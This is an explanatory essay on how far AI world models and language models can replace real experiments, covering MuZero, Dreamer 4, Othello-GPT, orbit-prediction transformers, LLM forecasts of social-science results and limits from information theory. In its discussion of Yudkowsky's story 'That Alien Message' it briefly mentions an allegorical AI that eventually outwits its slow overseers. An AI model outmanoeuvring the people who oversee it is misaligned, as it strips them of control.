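Covered cups are about 16 degrees cooler on average, although a lid keeps every cup warmer than it would be without one. If the record omits the waiting times, a model achieves the lowest possible loss by predicting 60.5°C for a covered cup. Someone who used these predictions to decide how to keep coffee hot would wrongly leave the lid off.

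The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes the two questions in his notation. The average temperature $T$ of the cups that happen to have lids is $E[T \mid \text{lid}]$. The average after somebody puts lids on all the cups is $E[T \mid do(\text{lid})]$. If waiting time, $w$, is the only thing that affects both who takes a lid and how warm the coffee is, then

$$E[T \mid do(\text{lid})] = \sum_w P(w)\, E[T \mid \text{lid}, w]$$

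Half of all the cups waited five minutes and half waited thirty, so the average temperature would be 70.5°C if every cup had a lid and 64°C if none did. Lids therefore raise the average by 6.5°C.

Scale alone does not solve the problem. Ten million more records without waiting times would still lack the information needed, and we would be more confident in the wrong answer.

A language model is better placed than the café, however, because its training text includes physics books that explain why lids keep drinks warm and reports of experiments in which somebody chose at random which cups to cover. A model that only predicts text can therefore learn a great deal about causes from people who have intervened. The difficulty returns when it has to predict the effect of something nobody has tried. It then has to identify which patterns in its data would still hold after the intervention, and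 the data may contain no evidence of which ones would.

### Planning and practising in a learned model

Some narrower AI systems run useful simulations in world models they have learned themselves. DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known example. It searches ahead like AlphaZero, but its search uses a learned model instead of the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how it works.

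One part of the network turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Another part takes this state and a move that MuZero is considering, and computes the next hidden state and any points the move would score. A third part rates the moves and predicts the result, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero can therefore simulate many moves in a row without playing them in the real game. It runs 800 such simulations before each move in Go and 50 before each move in an Atari video game. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions for the next five steps better match what happened in the game and the results of its searches.

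MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. Its learned model of Go also still worked in much longer searches than those it had trained on. Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *MuZero* (2020) that increasing the time for each move from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds raised its playing strength by over 1,000 Elo points, about the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator, improved almost identically. In Atari games, the gains from searching levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may be less accurate there.

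MuZero's data come from interventions, because it chooses its own moves and observes the results. This helps it avoid the café's mistake, but it needs many interventions. The largest Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play at the normal 60 frames a second. The runs took only 12 hours because a computer can play Atari games thousands of times faster than that, but no laboratory can speed up trials on patients or crops in the same way. Another version, which mostly re-planned moves from old games, used a hundredth of the frames. Its median score was still about seven times that of human testers, compared with about 20 times for the full version.

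MuZero's world model is also very narrow. It is trained to predict only moves, scores and results, so its hidden state need not contain anything else. A MuZero for coffee might learn to predict whether the drinker will be satisfied without representing the temperature. The model's accuracy is limited even within a game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (Jinke He, 2023) reports that the learned model is poor at evaluating styles of play that were absent from its training. MuZero still plays well because its search favours moves that its network already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those moves. A scientist looking for something new would often want to search outside the network's preferred options, where the model is less accurate.

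The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practice inside a learned model of their environment. *DreamTest* (2026) explains the design of the earlier versions. While the agent watches real events, one part of the model infers the hidden state from observations, and another learns to predict that state without the latest observation. During imagined practice, the model uses only the predictions. These agents then went back to the real environment for new data, which Hafner told the podcast TalkRL would "patch holes" in the world model.

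Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft using 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without collecting more data from the game. They first trained a world model with two billion parameters to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. They then trained it to imitate the players and to recognise success at 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning on scenes the model generated, each starting from a recorded moment, while the world model stayed fixed.

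The researchers tested the finished agent in 1,000 real hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent that imitated the same players but started from one of Google's general vision-language models made an iron pickaxe in 11%. The finished agent found diamonds in 0.7% of games, or about seven. Experienced people take about 20 minutes on average to find one. The researchers also gave the agent a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond, so it did not have to discover that it needed an iron pickaxe. Practice inside the learned model still made the agent more successful and faster than imitation alone, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks.

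Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the world model to see whether it responded correctly to unusual actions. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the larger version of a rival model called Oasis. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. In recorded games, a few blocks in a row are probably a good sign that a building will follow, so Oasis seems to have made the same mistake as the café, predicting what usually comes next rather than what the player's action caused.

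Dreamer 4 has safeguards against this. The part that predicts the next frame is not given the agent's task. Otherwise it might learn from the recordings that players who want diamonds tend to get them, and predict that diamonds will appear because the agent's task is to find them. The researchers also trained that part on ordinary play rather than the selection rich in successes, which would have made its predictions too optimistic.

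The model needed surprisingly few examples of actions. Given mouse and keyboard records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it kept 85% or all of the benefit of having every record, depending on the measure of similarity between predicted and real images. It apparently learned most of how the game behaves by watching, and used the small sample of actions to learn what the player controls. Nvidia's DreamDojo applies a similar idea to robots. It learns from 44,000 hours of first-person human video by inferring the action between frames, and then trains on a particular robot, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*.

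Both results weaken the claim that a system must act for itself before it can learn about the consequences of actions. But a Minecraft recording shows nearly everything that influences the player and the outcome, whereas most medical and economic records are more like the café's, which left out the one fact that mattered.

Dreamer 4 also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Minecraft has two regions, the Nether and the End, with their own landscapes and materials. When the model was trained on videos of these places but no actions from them, it kept about three-quarters or more of its usual advantage in predicting the effects of actions there. When it was trained on no video of the Nether at all, its predictions there were poor.

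## How well do present models simulate the world?

MuZero and Dreamer each have a world model by design. A language model has no such built-in component, so any world model it uses must have formed during training. Researchers have looked for world models inside small networks, asked large language models to act as simulators, and compared models' forecasts with the results of real experiments. The models often do well in conditions that resemble their training data and much worse elsewhere.

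### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the network never received the rules or saw a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that opened with one particular move out of the four possible.

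Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the network might have learned to track the board. To test this, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict what is on each square from the network's activations. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the information came from the network's training and not from the probe's.

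A simpler probe, which could only add up activations with fixed weights, did badly at telling whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than its colour, and that a simple probe can easily read whose disc it is.

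A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe's output showed a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which is good evidence that it uses its internal board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work supports the view that the network first updates this board and then computes the legal moves from it.

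A second network learned from about 140,000 championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9% of squares. This network had far fewer games to learn from, and skilled players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches.

### A street map behind taxi routes

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are almost never full.

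They proposed a stricter test called compression. If two taxi routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A network that correctly tracks the taxi's location should therefore accept the same continuations after both routes.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on rides through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each ride listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns, such as north or south-west. One transformer learned from the shortest routes, and 97% of the routes it produced were the shortest possible. Another learned from random walks. Both almost always predicted a legal next turn, but the random-walk transformer passed the compression test only about half the time, and the shortest-route transformer about a tenth of the time.

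The networks also performed badly after detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of turns, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust, but it still failed on about half the routes when 75% of turns were replaced. The researchers drew the map implied by that network's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the real map.

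Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the same random-walk network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. For 89% of legal moves, they could use a probe to identify the next intersection. They also edited the network's internal representation to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit.

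According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but fails because it loses track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position is weak, noise can make a wrong intersection the most active. Most of these errors are harmless because the network uses similar patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This describes only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides, compared with 5.4% in the test used to produce the reconstructed map.

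This explanation is convincing but incomplete. Artificially strengthening the signal for the true position raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, but in a version of the detour test it raised the success rate only from 63% to 72%. Also, only the networks trained on random walks have an accurate map. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections, so the original verdict seems right for that network.

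Random and purposeful training data also led to different results in Othello. When Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two networks, the one trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different even when they led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the game took unusual turns. Human writing is probably more like championship games than random ones, because people mostly record actions they took for a reason. A model trained on human writing may therefore be bad at predicting what would happen if somebody did something that sensible people don't do, as many experiments require.

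### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that could predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law.

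Their test looks at what a trained network assumes when it learns something new from a few examples. Othello provides the simplest case. Suppose two different orders of moves lead to the same board. The researchers label every board 0 or 1 at random, train a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and see what labels $\hat{y}$ it gives to other games. They repeat this with 100 random labellings and measure two things:

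$$P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{same board}) \qquad P(\hat{y}_i \neq \hat{y}_j \mid \text{different boards})$$

A network that represents Othello games by their boards should always give the same label to two games with the same board, and often give different labels to games with different boards. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these two measures, no better than a transformer that had not been trained on the game. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. However, after further training, it correctly identified which player had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network without the earlier Othello training. The test may therefore miss some useful knowledge.

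Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained copies of it to predict simple combinations of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newton's theory. The copies often gave similar answers for very different situations, and their answers often differed when the situations were very similar.

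The researchers also trained the network to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. They used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the force came out as proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and four other samples produced four other nonsensical laws. A very simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in all five samples, so the task was not impossible.

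In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that token 3,500 lay next to token 3,501, and it learned the spatial layout only imprecisely. Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits, gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

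A network that could look back over 100 earlier positions then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. Probes could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. When the researchers let the network see only the two latest positions, the force became readable almost perfectly instead. Two positions are enough because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and gravity determines the rest:

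$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec{r}_t}{|\vec{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. The network is given too few past positions to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the pull of gravity.

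This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent forces. But the researchers knew in advance that two positions would be enough, and a scientist studying an unknown law would not know this. The network that fitted ellipses also made the more accurate long-range predictions, because noise affected it less. Training that rewards only prediction would therefore favour Kepler's approach over Newton's. This is a problem for the idea, central to the simulation claim, that good prediction requires learning the process behind the data.

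### What small networks can tell us about large ones

These networks were trained only on lists of moves or positions. The orbit network's failure shows that accurate prediction alone doesn't prove a model has learned Newton's law. Large language models may still have learned it, since they were also trained on physics textbooks and can state the law when asked. The orbit network is a closer comparison when nobody knows the law, because no textbook contains it.

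A model can also know a law without recognising when it applies. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments, along with the true force at ten of them. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the other moments were poor. This is weak evidence, since each model saw only five solar systems and had to write out hundreds of numbers, a job better suited to a short program. Newer models may well do better.

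The 2024 study also tested large models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues would be consistent with each set. It scored only 0.21 out of 1 on this kind of consistency, which the study calls compression. GPT-4 could therefore find the right answer without keeping consistent track of the possibilities, but a long simulation would require keeping track of them.

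### Language models as text-game simulators

Researchers can also test a model without looking inside it, by asking it what will happen next. Wang, Todd and colleagues did this with 31 text games about everyday science in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024). They gave GPT-4 a complete list of the objects in a game and their properties, an action, and usually the rules, and asked it for the list as it would be after the action. For example, if the player turns on a tap, the tap's state changes, and then the cup below it fills with water.

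When the action changed something, GPT-4 got the whole new state right at most 59.9% of the time. It was much better at predicting the direct effects of an action, such as the tap being on (up to 77%), than the changes that then happened on their own, such as the cup filling (up to 50%). Many of its mistakes involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as calculating a temperature. In a small comparison on games that GPT-4 found hard, four of the researchers averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

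Each question started from the correct state, so GPT-4's mistakes could not build up as they would in a real simulation. With 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps in a row right is about 0.6%. A model would need to be right about 93% of the time to have an even chance of getting all ten right. However, the scoring was strict, because one wrong property made the whole state count as wrong, even if that property had no effect on the rest of the game.

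GPT-4 came out in 2023, so its score is weak evidence about current models. Developers have since begun to train language models specifically as simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this approach to the text that software agents work with, such as a command's output or a description of an app's screen. It cites earlier findings that training on recorded examples makes simulations substantially more accurate, although the improvement depends on the environment's complexity and how much of its behaviour the examples cover. Reinforcement learning has improved accuracy further.

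A simulator that scores higher may not be more useful. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that researchers often score a simulated state by how closely its wording matches the real state's, but a close match doesn't guarantee that an agent would make the same decision in both. For example, a simulated shop page that omitted only the words "sold out" would score highly, but an agent that relied on it would try to buy an out-of-stock item.

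### Simulating people

Social scientists would like to try out surveys and experiments on simulated people before paying real participants. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether such simulations improve with scale. Ziems, Held and colleagues tested 85 models that differed in size and computation but had the same design and source of training text. The largest training runs used $10^{20}$ operations, about a six-thousandth as many as Chinchilla's training. To see how lower loss translates into accuracy, they also tested 35 publicly available models with up to 70 billion parameters.

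The models predicted how groups of people, defined by characteristics such as country, age and religion, had answered the World Values Survey. They also predicted what participants did next in psychological experiments, many of which involved choosing repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. Finally, they predicted how Americans in a long-running study had answered a question in 2019, given their answers in earlier years. Loss fell steadily on all three tasks as computation rose, and computation explained 85% to 97% of the variation in loss.

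How much this would help in practice varied widely.

| Task | Present result | Projected effect of more computation |
|---|---|---|
| A psychology experiment that scaled well | 72% accuracy | 90% accuracy with about 40 times as much |
| Survey answers in Myanmar | Large error | Error near zero with about 83 times as much |
| Americans' answers in 2019 | 65% accuracy | 70% accuracy with over 1,000 times as much |

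If computation for the largest runs keeps growing fourfold a year, the thousandfold increase needed to gain five percentage points would take five years. Ziems and colleagues estimate that accuracy on this task would never exceed 77%, however much computation developers used. The projection for Myanmar looks too optimistic because it extends a straight line until the error reaches zero. The line would soon predict a negative error, which is impossible, so improvement must slow at some point. The researchers advise treating all these projections as rough.

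The researchers do not expect scale alone to improve results on at least a third of the psychology experiments. For example, larger models were no better at reproducing people's aversion to risk or how people use what they learn about one option to judge related ones. Further training on the experiments also didn't help on most of the hardest tasks, where models with 8 billion parameters did no better than models with 0.5 billion. One plausible reason is that simulating a person includes simulating their habits and mistakes, which a model can fail to learn even as it becomes better at reasoning.

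The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models without reinforcement learning or long reasoning. It also mostly tests predictions of what people do in situations much like those the model has read about. Predicting how people would respond to a new policy is harder, for the same reason that the effect of the café's lids is hard to predict.

### Forecasting experiments before seeing the results

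Forecasting a real experiment is the closest test of the simulation claim, provided the model hasn't already read the result. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) describes BrainBench, a neuroscience test that uses abstracts from papers published in 2023. Each question shows two versions of an abstract that differ only in the reported findings, and the task is to pick the genuine one. The researchers took a model's choice to be the version it gave the higher probability. On average, language models were right 81% of the time and human experts 63%.

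The papers might have been in some models' training data. To check, the researchers measured how well each model predicted an abstract and compared this with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A model predicts memorised text far better than the text's compressibility would suggest, and they found no sign of this in the abstracts.

The advantage over experts is impressive, but choosing between two results is much easier than predicting one without being given options. The researchers wrote the background and methods in the genuine abstract after they knew the result, so those parts may contain hints. The test also measures how well models predict published results, which may not replicate.

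In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to forecast the results of 70 survey experiments on Americans. GPT-4 predicted how people would respond with and without a treatment, such as reading a persuasive message, and the difference was its forecast of the treatment's effect. The correlation between the forecasts and the real effects was 0.85. To rule out the possibility that GPT-4 had seen the results in training, the researchers looked separately at studies that were unpublished when its training data ended, and the correlation was just as high. GPT-4 also did at least as well as members of the public who made the same forecasts.

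That is strong evidence that a language model can predict the effects of some interventions that it has never read about. But a high correlation shows only that the model ranked the effects well. It would still be perfect if every forecast were twice the true effect. The experiments also used the kinds of people and messages that are common in a model's training text. Ziems and colleagues' results for Pakistan and Myanmar suggest that forecasts for less familiar populations would be less reliable. General ability explained 60% of the differences in how well models predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 6% for Pakistanis and 8% for people in Myanmar.

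*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two AI research ideas had performed better. The test used only papers published after the model's training data ended, to avoid testing the model on results it had already seen. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up related papers was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64% and human experts scored 49%. The experts did no better than chance, so beating them is a low bar. Accuracy of 64% could still save a laboratory a lot of money by helping it decide which experiments to run first, but the laboratory would have to run them to get the results.

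### Scale and unfamiliar conditions

Ziems and colleagues' controlled comparison shows that accuracy can rise with scale, but other results suggest that training data often matters more. On BrainBench, models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. In Wen and colleagues' study, o3, a more advanced reasoning model than GPT-4.1, did no better than chance without training on earlier pairs, even when given the same background papers. Beckmann and colleagues found that a much smaller taxi network trained on random walks lost its place only a third as often as the original, although its map was about equally accurate. Training on the shortest routes instead of random walks did far more damage than any change in size.

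With 7,000 tokens per coordinate, the orbit network's blurred map also improved more and more slowly as Liu and colleagues added training data of the same kind, but it improved dramatically when they reduced the number of tokens to 128. Developers can make such changes only after somebody notices that something is wrong, and the researchers could notice it with the orbits only because they already knew the right answer.

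Larger training sets cover more of the situations that users care about. This may be enough for many practical purposes, including most of the survey experiments that GPT-4 forecast so well. But scientists looking for new effects often learn the most from experiments whose results existing records do not settle, and a model's past accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will predict those. For example, a network that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces can predict the same familiar orbits almost equally well. The difference may become obvious only when something unfamiliar happens, such as a second star passing close to the planet.

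## What can simulation teach, and what needs a real experiment?

A simulation can show a reasoner what its existing knowledge implies, but not which of two laws the world obeys if both fit everything the reasoner knows. Working out those implications can still be informative. Scientists have changed their minds about nature just by thinking, most famously in a thought experiment about falling stones.

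### Galileo's stones

In a dialogue published in 1638, Galileo argued against the Aristotelian belief that heavier bodies fall faster. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the belief were right, the light stone would hold the heavy one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it would have to fall faster, which is a contradiction. Galileo concluded that all bodies would fall at the same speed if air did not slow them.

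Philosophers disagree about how such an argument can produce knowledge without anyone dropping a stone. John Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form. Anyone can rewrite it as premises and a conclusion, and it is only as reliable as those premises. James Robert Brown thinks that a few thought experiments, including this one, both refute an old theory and let the thinker grasp a law of nature directly, much as (on his view) mathematicians perceive mathematical truths.

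Galileo's argument about falling stones fits Norton's account better because it has a hidden premise that only weight could affect how fast a body falls. If iron fell faster than wood, whatever the weight, an iron ball tied to a wooden one would fall at some speed in between, without contradiction. The world could have been like that, so physicists have kept checking. In 2022 the team behind the French satellite MICROSCOPE reported that titanium and platinum fall equally fast to about one part in $10^{15}$. Galileo's reasoning refuted the rule that speed depends on weight alone, but physicists needed measurements to establish that the material makes no difference.

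Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), reviews evidence that people and AI systems can learn without new observations, by explaining, simulating, drawing analogies and reasoning. In one study, thought experiments led people to give inconsistent answers about force and motion, some in line with Newton and some based on a common misconception. Afterwards they were less likely to repeat the misconception. GPT-4 did something similar when a user asked whether 420 is 60% of 700. It answered no, multiplied 700 by 0.6 while explaining its answer, got 420 and corrected itself.

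Lombrozo's explanation is that a mind can contain information in a form it cannot yet use. Someone who rewrites MDCCXLVI as 1746 has learned nothing about the world, but can now use long division on the number. A mind with unlimited time and memory could draw every conclusion as soon as it learned the premises. Real minds and machines have to work out conclusions as they need them, so each one can come as a discovery. The conclusion may still be false, because even a valid argument can reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false.

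### What computation can and cannot add

Information theory makes the limit precise. Let $W$ be some fact about the world, $X$ all the data a reasoner has, and $Y$ anything it computes from those data. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where $I(X;W)$ is the number of bits that $X$ reveals about $W$. Computation can lose information about the world but never add any.

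Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an instrument points to the right one 90% of the time. One reading provides about 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. However long a computer analyzes that reading, it can't justify more than 90% confidence in either theory. A second, independent reading that agrees with the first would raise the figure to nearly 99%. A million simulated readings would leave it at 90%, because the computer has to generate them from information it already has.

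For a language model, $X$ includes everything in its training data, so the ceiling may be very high. The inequality also doesn't account for the computation that thinking requires. Under it, the prime factors of a huge number count as known to anyone who has the number, even though nobody may be able to find them.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this is why the standard theory handles AlphaZero so badly. The rules of chess and the training algorithm fit into a short program, so by the standard measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing by playing itself. But its network ended up with megabytes of chess knowledge that nobody had before. They propose a measure for reasoners with limited computation. Among all programs $P$ that can run within a given time, it picks the one that minimises

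$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data $X$ using the program's predictions. The length of the program that minimizes the total is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that a reasoner with that much time can learn from the data. The second term measures what still looks random to that reasoner.

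Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each on or off, would look after 48 updates. In each update, a fixed rule sets every cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 15 produced simple patterns that the models learned almost immediately. Under rule 30, the models made no progress, as if the cells had been set by coin tosses. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, because the rule creates patterns that move along the row and collide. The three rules are equally short, so the length of a law is a poor guide to how much there is to learn from its consequences.

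A reasoner that could run rule 54 would not need a catalogue of moving patterns. In a further experiment, models that had to predict the final row in a single step learned more and more of this kind of structure. With enough computation, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, probably because it had learned the short rule itself.

The reply is right about a reasoner with limited time, which learns something by working out consequences. But the inequality still holds. If nature followed rule 30 and the simulator ran rule 54, the reasoner would learn nothing true about nature, however thoroughly it studied the moving patterns. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

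### How much could three video frames reveal?

Yudkowsky thinks that existing data imply far more than people notice. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans stand for an AI and aliens stand for us. Stars change brightness, one each second, until the changes encode a grid of about four million bits. Another grid arrives every ten years. Scientists on this Earth, where the average IQ is 140, work out the physics of the universe the grids come from, and eventually outwit its slow and not very intelligent inhabitants.

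Yudkowsky's most disputed claim in the story is that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. General relativity is Einstein's theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky's standard is an ideal reasoner that considers every theory anyone could write as a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. The equations of general relativity are short. If the program took 8,000 bits, a one-megabyte image would contain a thousand times as many, so the raw quantity of data is no obstacle.

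The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that most of those bits are about the wrong things. A few frames could reveal that objects exist, that they have three dimensions and that the apple accelerates steadily. Further frames add very little.

The frames might even be evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract each other, because two falling apples don't visibly approach each other. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that an object some $10^{25}$ times heavier than anything in view lies out of sight. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is on an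 accelerating spaceship.

The video also can't show how gravity changes with distance. When an apple falls one metre, the Earth's pull on it grows by about three parts in ten million if gravity follows Newton's inverse-square law, and by about five if it follows an inverse-cube law. No webcam could detect the difference. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in the 1790s, but he needed a very delicate balance in a case that kept out draughts. As titotal points out, people only do that kind of experiment deliberately.

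General relativity has a further disadvantage. If its program is 100 bits longer than Newton's, the ideal reasoner starts by giving it about $10^{-30}$ of the probability it gives Newton's theory. Frames that fit both theories equally well don't change that ratio. The theory would be on the list, as the story says, but so would an enormous number of others, and the AI would have no reason to act on it. The pictures of an apple and grass in titotal's post were computer graphics, made by software that contained neither theory of gravity.

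Yudkowsky is right that people use data inefficiently and that a better reasoner could get by with fewer experiments, but he is wrong to assume that any rich stream of data will do. Even a simple program can find a law if it has suitable data. According to *Superintelligence and physical law*, a program that tries billions of formulas and favours simple ones took a few hours to find the equation governing a double pendulum from records of its motion.

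The heroes of the story depend heavily on observation. They rule out one of their two leading theories after seeing the second grid and substantially revise the other after the third. Later they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. Real language models have also read about experiments done over centuries, so they are in a far better position than an AI with a webcam, as titotal accepts.

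### When several theories fit the same data

Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity predict almost the same motion for a falling apple, but different paths for starlight passing close to the Sun. General relativity predicts that the Sun bends the light by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, and a Newtonian calculation gives half of that. A computer can work out both numbers in an instant, but Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues had to photograph stars during the eclipse of 1919 to find out which was right.

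A physicist points out in a Science 2.0 column that researchers have already built elaborate theories that would unite gravity with quantum mechanics, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but currently lack the measurements to choose between them. An AI could add another theory, perhaps a better one, but researchers would still need measurements to test it.

Reasoning can still reduce the number of theories that need experiments. The columnist proposes using AI to discard theories that contradict themselves or known results, then to calculate where the remaining theories disagree and how precise a measurement would have to be to distinguish them. The tests might require anything from a laboratory bench to a telescope or an accelerator. The columnist would not call a theory testable if it could be tested only with an accelerator as large as the Earth's orbit. AI might also run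 the experiments one day, but somebody or something would have to build the apparatus.

An AI that predicts a known result provides much weaker evidence than one that predicts an unknown result. The known result may have been in its training data, and its developers may have tried many theories before publishing the one that worked. If they tried 1,000 theories, each with a 1% chance of matching the known number by luck, about ten would match. Specific numerical predictions published before anyone had taken the measurements would convince the columnist.

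### When the calculation is too expensive

Scientists sometimes know the laws but lack the computing power to work out the result. An exact description of 50 interacting quantum particles, each with only two possible states, takes about $10^{15}$ numbers. For 300 particles, it takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many molecules of interest to chemists have hundreds of electrons, so chemists use approximations. These are often very good, but when one fails for an unfamiliar material, the only practical way to find out may be to measure the material, which gives the result without a calculation.

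Missing information also increases the computation a simulation needs. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells under rule 30 and had a model predict the result cell by cell. The computation needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the model tried every possible combination and dropped those that the visible results ruled out. Twenty hidden cells allow about a million combinations, and sixty allow about $10^{18}$. A biologist who doesn't know the state of sixty genes in a cell may do better to measure them than to simulate every case.

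Greater intelligence helps more here than with rival theories, because a clever reasoner can find shortcuts, as the models did under rule 54. They apparently could not find one under rule 30, and nobody can say in advance which problems have one.

### When small errors grow

In a chaotic system, prediction fails even when scientists know the laws and can afford the calculation, because tiny errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If a measurement of the starting state is wrong by $\delta$, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of $\Delta$, the forecast remains useful for about

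$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

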